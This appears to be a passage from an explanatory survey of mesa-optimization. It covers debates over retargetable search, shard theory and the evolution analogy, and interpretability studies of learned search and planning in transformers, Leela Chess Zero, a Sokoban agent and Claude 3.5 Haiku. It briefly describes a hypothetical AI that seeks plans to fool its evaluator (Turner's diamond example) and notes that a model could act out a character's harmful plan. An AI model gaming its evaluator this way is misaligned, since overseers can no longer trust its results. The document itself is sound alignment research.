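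*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished draft, uses this limitation to object to the 2019 argument. An optimization algorithm is short in most programming languages because the code inside a loop appears once and runs many times. A transformer uses each weight only once on the way from input to output, so it would need a separate copy of the evaluation step for every round of a search. Search may therefore be one of the less compact things for it to learn. The objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model runs through the same weights again for each new piece of text, with the earlier text as input, which gives it a loop.

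None of these arguments is a proof. Wentworth hopes to prove what he calls selection theorems, which would show that any system selected for doing well across a broad class of environments must have a certain internal structure, such as a model of the world or a separately stored goal. Existing coherence theorems show roughly that if nobody can exploit an agent's choices, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. These theorems constrain only behavior, and a set of heuristics could behave the same way.

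### Retargeting the search

Wentworth is interested in retargetability because of an AI alignment proposal he made in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that researchers can read a network's internals well, that some of the network's concepts match human ones, and that the network plans by retargetable search. Researchers could then find the concept they want the AI to serve, such as the user's intentions, and make it the goal of the search. This would solve inner alignment by setting the goal directly. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

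Rohin Shah doubted that retargeting a search would be enough. A model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating those plans. If the part that generates them has adapted to the old goal, comparing them by a new goal only selects the best of an unsuitable set.

Wentworth answered that relaxation can produce heuristics for a new goal. Shah then described two designs. If the whole system is one A* search with a permanent goal, training is likely to fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. If the system instead calls a search routine with one subgoal after another, the part that needs aligning is whatever chooses the subgoals. Shah did not see what the mesa-objective of this second system would be.

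Wentworth had in mind something like the reusable routine. He proposed retargeting only the outermost call, so that the routine could still call itself on subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained network might be built this way and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to such a network. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

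Another commenter illustrated this kind of tuning with the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve other goals, but the heuristics that make it fast are designed for winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, it would need new heuristics and endgame tables. Someone replied that such specialized systems would not be the general ones that pose most of the danger. The commenter still thought that a retargeted system would lose out to competitors whose skills matched their goals.

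Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone who could read and edit an adult's brain could easily retarget that person's search. Shah doubted it. Wentworth thought they could, since people take on arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them, but he expected the result to pursue its target single-mindedly and be very different from a normal human.

### Many influences and no single objective

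Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, suggests that there may be no outermost goal to replace. It holds that experience builds up shards, learned influences on decisions that are active only in certain contexts. Their example, also described in *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, is a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a pouch it can see, then to look around for one, later to keep track of where the pouch is, and eventually to make crude plans. The baby's juice shard then favors plans that lead to juice, and other shards favor other plans. Such a system can plan, and perhaps even search, without ranking its plans by one objective.

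Turner developed the consequences for alignment in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Outer alignment means finding a loss function that would be safe to optimize, and inner alignment means producing a model that optimizes it. Turner argues that this confuses a tool with its product. A loss function shapes a network and doesn't have to resemble it, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. His example is an AI trained to make diamonds by maximizing an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the training succeeds completely, the AI cares about high estimates and will look for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist. He would rather train in decision-making routines that respond to diamonds themselves, such as one that proposes going to any nearby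 diamond.

Much of Turner's essay is about which training plans are wise, and he does not reject every use of the inner/outer distinction. The essay matters for the definition of "mesa-optimizer" because a collection of shards might have no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. Turner regards human values as an example, since people do not simply pursue whatever the brain's reward circuitry rewards.

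On AXRP, Pope said that people's values affect both how they rank plans and which plans come to mind. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear. If trained networks are similar, Shah was right to worry about the part that generates plans, because replacing the criterion that ranks them would leave many of the old values in place.

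Richard Ngo complained that shard theory mostly restates the common assumption among machine learning researchers that networks are just sets of heuristics. He thinks the more interesting question is how heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts. For example, a person's concern for others in particular situations can grow into a utilitarian outlook that guides all their plans. On this view, coherent agents may emerge from collections of shards, and a network without a single objective at one stage of training could have one later.

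Another critic said that shard theory begins with simple reflexes, ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, and leaves out what happens in between. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial but said he had always understood the theory to be about how intelligence gradually develops from interlocking heuristics. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* argues that shard theory, whose emphasis on context resembles conditioning in psychology, neglects top-down influences that may make the brain's learning of values less dependent on local context.

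### A difference of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting a separate search module in current networks. A chess grandmaster with one second to move, for example, probably has no time to work through a tree of possible moves and relies on heuristics built up over years of play, often with careful calculation. The chosen move approximates what a search would have found. The essay suggests that networks similarly combine many heuristics with fragments of search, and that these abilities will grow gradually across generations of models, with no clear point at which a model becomes a mesa-optimizer.

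The argument relies on the limits of one pass through a network. If each layer could perform one step of tree search, a network with *n* layers could perform only *n* steps, and it would probably do better with heuristics. Networks can also pack several computations into the same units, which favors compressed shortcuts over a neat algorithm. AlphaGo Zero still had an Elo rating of 3,055 without its tree search. The essay acknowledges that this rating doesn't show whether the network simulates moves internally or has heuristics good enough to replace simulation.

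The essay makes predictions that researchers can test. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which one has to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A standard solution, called dynamic programming, considers the items one at a time and updates a table of the best value for every limit *w*:

best(*i*, *w*) = max( best(*i* − 1, *w*), best(*i* − 1, *w* − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *v*<sub>*i*</sub> )

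Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and *v*<sub>*i*</sub> are the weight and value of item *i*. The formula compares the best total value without the item to the best total value with it, if the item fits. The essay predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will use heuristics that have only some aspects of optimization, rather than rediscover this procedure or the recursive alternative. It predicts the same for networks trained on mazes or chess. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree search could handle both.

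One commenter expected a network with enough layers to learn dynamic programming. A network that can do many computations at once could also have room to repeat a useful search step in every layer. An author replied that finding dynamic programming in a network would change their view "quite a bit". A negative result would be harder to interpret, because almost anything short of a textbook algorithm could be described as heuristics with some aspects of optimization. Researchers have since looked for search in networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

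### The evolution of humans

All sides cite human evolution. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who plan, but they mostly plan in pursuit of other goals and sometimes use contraception. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered this as an analogy for machine learning and, to some extent, as an existence proof that an optimization process can produce another optimizer with a different objective.

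Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the analogy between evolution and gradient descent fails. Genes set up a brain and its reward circuitry, and the brain's learning then produces behavior. Gradient descent shapes behavior far more directly, by adjusting the weights that generate it. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Death then erases what the brain has learned, except for what culture preserves. To recreate this situation, Pope argues, developers would have to build an inner learner whose training signal leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process has, and let it run unsupervised.

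Pope also denies that contraception is an example of a goal failing to carry over from training to deployment, because a modern person has a new brain that learned from different data, rather than an ancestral brain placed in a new environment.

Pope's inner optimizer is the brain's learning process, whereas the 2019 definition would apply to the planning that this process produces. On AXRP, he said that human learning is basically minimizing loss and responding to reward, much like deep learning. If so, humans would still be an existence proof, because something like deep learning produces a planner within a single human life. The brain's learning would take the role that evolution has in the 2019 paper. But we still wouldn't know how often training produces planners, and Barnett's doubt about whether human planning meets the definition would remain.

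Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) disputes Pope's conditions, arguing that it does not matter whether anyone creates the inner optimizer deliberately or whether its advantage is a billionfold, as long as it is good enough at the relevant tasks. He adds that if humans had ended up caring mainly about genetic fitness, everyone would have taken that as reassuring evidence about AI, so the actual outcome must also be evidence.

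Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. He thinks evolution's two levels of learning made the human outcome nearly certain, whether or not optimization processes in general tend toward such outcomes, so observing it should not change the odds that a general tendency exists. This follows if the two levels fully explain the outcome, but another critic doubted that they do. The critic argued that when training data is complicated, most ways of generalizing from it to new situations are bad, and that nobody has shown that neural networks favor the good ones.

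Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he replaces it with a fictional designer, Ev, who builds the human brain's learning algorithm and innate drives and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. When Ev returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control, and people with desires she could not have predicted. AI developers could get similar surprises if their systems kept learning and inventing new options for themselves. Byrnes thought that publicly available models at the time lacked this open-ended learning, and noted that developers can supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans.

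Models trained to reason at length restore part of the analogy with evolution. Such a model can take a great many steps on a hard problem before each training update, and one of Pope's readers suggested that this nearly meets his conditions. Another commenter argued that training pushes a model harder to learn general methods when the same neurons have to be useful many times within one training example.

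Someone replied to the suggestion about Pope's conditions by pointing out that training can reward or penalize what a model writes while reasoning, whereas evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into its genes. They added that the model keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next. They expected developers to eventually stop using human language for the reasoning, because it is not the best representation for every problem, and thought developers would then be unable to train on the reasoning's contents.

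## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for learned optimization in small transformers, a chess network, a puzzle-solving agent and large language models. They have found something like it in each, but it satisfies different definitions in different cases.

### Fitting a model to the examples in the input

A transformer can often learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. It reads its input as a series of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To update a token, a layer compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens and adds up their values, counting closer matches more. Standard attention first converts the match scores into shares that sum to one, a step that linear attention skips.

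One linear attention layer can perform exactly one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 3, and the task is to predict the target for (1, 1). A linear model multiplies the two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Its loss is half the mean squared error,

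*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*w* · *x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

where *N* = 2 is the number of examples. If the weights start at zero and the step size is 1, a gradient step changes them to ½ [2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1)] = (1, 1.5). The prediction for (1, 1) is then 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

The attention layer gets the same answer without computing the weights (1, 1.5). It uses the inputs as keys, the targets as values and (1, 1) as the query. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the layer adds 1 × 2 and 1 × 3 to get 5, then multiplies by a built-in factor of ½ to get 2.5. A second layer could take another step, to 3.75. Further steps would approach 5, the prediction from the weights (2, 3), which fit both examples exactly.

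To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on random regression problems and compared it with their hand-built version. After a simple rescaling, they could average the two sets of weights without increasing the loss. Both versions also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent but closely matched a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step.

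These networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples. For the follow-up paper *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence of numbers. A different random rule generated each sequence, so memorizing one rule would not help. In a standard seven-layer transformer, the first layer joined each item to the one before it, which created pairs of inputs and targets. The researchers then used probes, simple models trained to extract information from a network's activity. Probes predicted the next item better from deeper layers, and the whole network's errors closely followed those of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers called this mechanism a mesa-optimizer because the network had acquired it through training.

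The name fits the 2019 wording fairly well. The search space is the set of possible linear models, and the objective is the squared error on the input so far. The layers never calculate this error as a score or compare two finished models, so the objective is present only in the form of the update. But Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and it would be odd to exclude a network that runs it. Flint's requirement that the system recover after a disturbance is harder to meet. In the hand-built version, each layer subtracts the part it accounts for from the examples' targets and passes on the remainder. If somebody changed the running prediction halfway through, the error would persist through later layers, because they never compare the prediction with the original targets.

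It is much less clear that language models work this way. The 2022 paper states that its findings probably explain only "a limited part of a complex process". *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that the order of the examples affects real language models differently than it affects gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained networks, which cannot learn from examples, score about as well as trained ones on some of the similarity measures that earlier researchers used as evidence.

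Designers can also build the optimization into a network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer that finds the best-fitting linear model for all the input so far, with a small penalty on large weights. In the example above, it would go almost directly to 5. The layer calls a standard equation solver, which repeats its steps until the answer is accurate enough, so some texts take more computation than others. Language models trained with this layer, at sizes up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than comparable transformers but were worse at recalling details from earlier in the input. Interpretability tools aren't needed to find the optimizer in a MesaNet, because its designers wrote down both the solver and the objective. Training determines only the keys, values and queries, and therefore which regression problem the solver gets.

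Neither kind of regression solver poses the risk that made people worry about mesa-optimizers. Each scores settings of a small predictive model by how well they fit the numbers in its input. It doesn't choose actions by their effects on the world, and neither misleading anyone nor preparing for a later input would improve that fit.

The learned objective can still be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks a list of separate regression examples. The first layer still paired every item with the next, so the network was also predicting each example's input from the previous example's answer. Predictions got worse for a while before they improved. Adding a specially trained separator between examples helped considerably. In the 2019 paper's terms, the mesa-objective suited the training data but not the new task, though the only consequence was less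 accurate regression.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is closer to what the 2019 paper describes, because the options are moves in a game and the goal is to win. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the tree search and studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass and is still rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the token for the square where the piece would land.

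"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies Leela Chess Zero using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, it should represent this third move while it is still choosing the first.

To check, they used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on a different input. They altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. Doing this in layer 10 on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88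 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and can pass different information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues ablated this connection (set it to zero) and left the head's other 4,095 connections unchanged. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Patching and ablation show that the network uses this information, whereas the probe shows only that it is present.

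None of this establishes search in the 2019 sense. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and state that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. They also chose difficult positions, where look-ahead was most likely.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested directly whether the chess network Leela compares lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though a probe could identify that move only with low accuracy.

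The same experiments showed considerable specialization among heads. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move was to a different square, especially if that move was checkmate. Other heads mattered more in other patterns. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The results resemble the mixture of heuristics and fragments of search that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted.

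Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the network's final choice was different. The tests from the 2024 study gave broadly the same results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was working, but the late layers had replaced the correct move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one.

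The researchers then shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The training objective did not require the preference for safety in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

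This weakens one reason for defining mesa-optimizers by their internals. Hubinger had hoped that knowing a model's algorithm would help predict its behavior on new inputs, but someone who predicted Leela's moves from its look-ahead would be wrong in thousands of puzzles. Leela's mesa-objective is also unclear. Besides proposing a move, the network estimates who will win from a position. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the one after the move it chose. So it has look-ahead and something like an objective, but its moves do not reliably maximize that objective.

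### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a recurrent network that plays the game by running the same three layers three times before each move. It keeps its internal state between moves, which gives it the kind of loop that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Its training was model-free, meaning it was not given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure.

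Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The researchers trained probes on the internal activations of a Sokoban-playing agent to predict whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form trails from boxes to targets.

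As the network runs, the trails extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels, an initial trail ran into an obstacle, and the arrows then changed to form a longer route or lead the box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate during the wait.

To test whether the plans cause the behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They altered its activity to represent "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. They got it to push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

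*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism from the weights of a similar agent. The network's state consists of channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Many channels stand for a direction. For instance, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

The agent begins a plan by activating these channels next to boxes and targets. Weights applied identically at every square then extend each path a little at a time, going straight where possible and turning when the path can't continue. A wall puts negative numbers into the channels, which stops the path there. The same weights carry the negative numbers back along the path and erase it, so another route can form. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

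Changing the parts had the effects expected from this description. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

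Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and contrast their agent with the regression solvers, which they do not consider agentic. The case is strong, because the network builds candidate routes, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest. Its objective is less clear-cut. The researchers liken the strength of a path to an estimate of its value, anchored at the targets. But the agent also lost 0.1 points of reward for every step in training, and the path channels do not represent length. The agent tends to take the shorter route because a shorter path connects to its target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. An observer would include "use short routes" in the behavioral objective, but would not find that preference among the network's representations, because it exists only in the timing of the search.

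The agent also fits Flint's definition well. Bush and colleagues found examples of it replanning when they made walls appear or disappear during a level. It falls short of Wentworth's general-purpose search because it can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets but not a new kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets. The steering experiments changed its route but not its goal. The mechanism also gives some support to the view that search and heuristics differ only in degree. Each path-extending weight is a local rule of thumb, roughly "keep going unless something is in the way", and the search consists of many such rules acting together.

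### Planning, characters and written reasoning in language models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a simple case of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its activity represented possible endings such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

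The model therefore planned an ending and composed the line to reach it. The experiment does not show that the model scored candidate endings against an explicit objective, and the goal lasted only as long as the line. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that this kind of explanation holds only for the prompt studied, while a weight-based explanation like theirs covers every input.

Even if researchers clearly identified search in a language model, they would still have to determine whose goal it served. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator that can portray many characters without being any of them. Predicting what a scheming politician says next may require working out how the politician could win. The plan then serves the character's goal, much as a novelist can plot a murder without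 wanting anybody dead. Given a different prompt, the same model would portray someone who wants the opposite.

On this view, it is a mistake to infer the model's mesa-objective from the goals of one character. But the 2019 definition does not depend on whose goals a search serves, so a model that runs a real search to portray a planner could still qualify as a mesa-optimizer. The distinction between model and character also provides limited reassurance if the model can act, since a character's harmful plan does the same damage when the model carries it out. The view fits best when a model is trained only to predict. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on the results the models achieve, which could make one character and its goals a stable feature of the model.

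Before answering, a reasoning model may search in readable text, writing out several approaches, checking them and abandoning the bad ones. Sandmann and colleagues mention that this process has been described as a search through possible chains of thought, guided by the language model. They add that reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful chains.

Whether this search is internal depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the network during a single pass, the text is outside it, like a person's written notes. If the system is everything that happens between the question and the answer, the text is part of its memory and the search is internal. The second boundary seems to suit the original concern better, because developers train and deploy the whole process. It would also make some mesa-optimizers easy to detect.

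However, the written search may not determine the answer. Leela's late layers override the results of its look-ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where late layers replace a correct answer with a false one suggested by the examples in the prompt. A written objective is evidence about what a model pursues, but a researcher would still have to look inside the network to confirm that the model pursues it.

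Working out what algorithm a network runs is difficult even in small networks. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban agent by hand and could not interpret 21 of them. They also found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan. Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela, whose network has only 109 million parameters, looks ahead, but they could not describe the algorithm it uses.

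Leading language models are far larger. To decide whether one is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, researchers would have to establish whether its choices come from a search over options or from learned heuristics. Finding that it represents a future word or a goal would not be enough, since a heuristic could use the same information.
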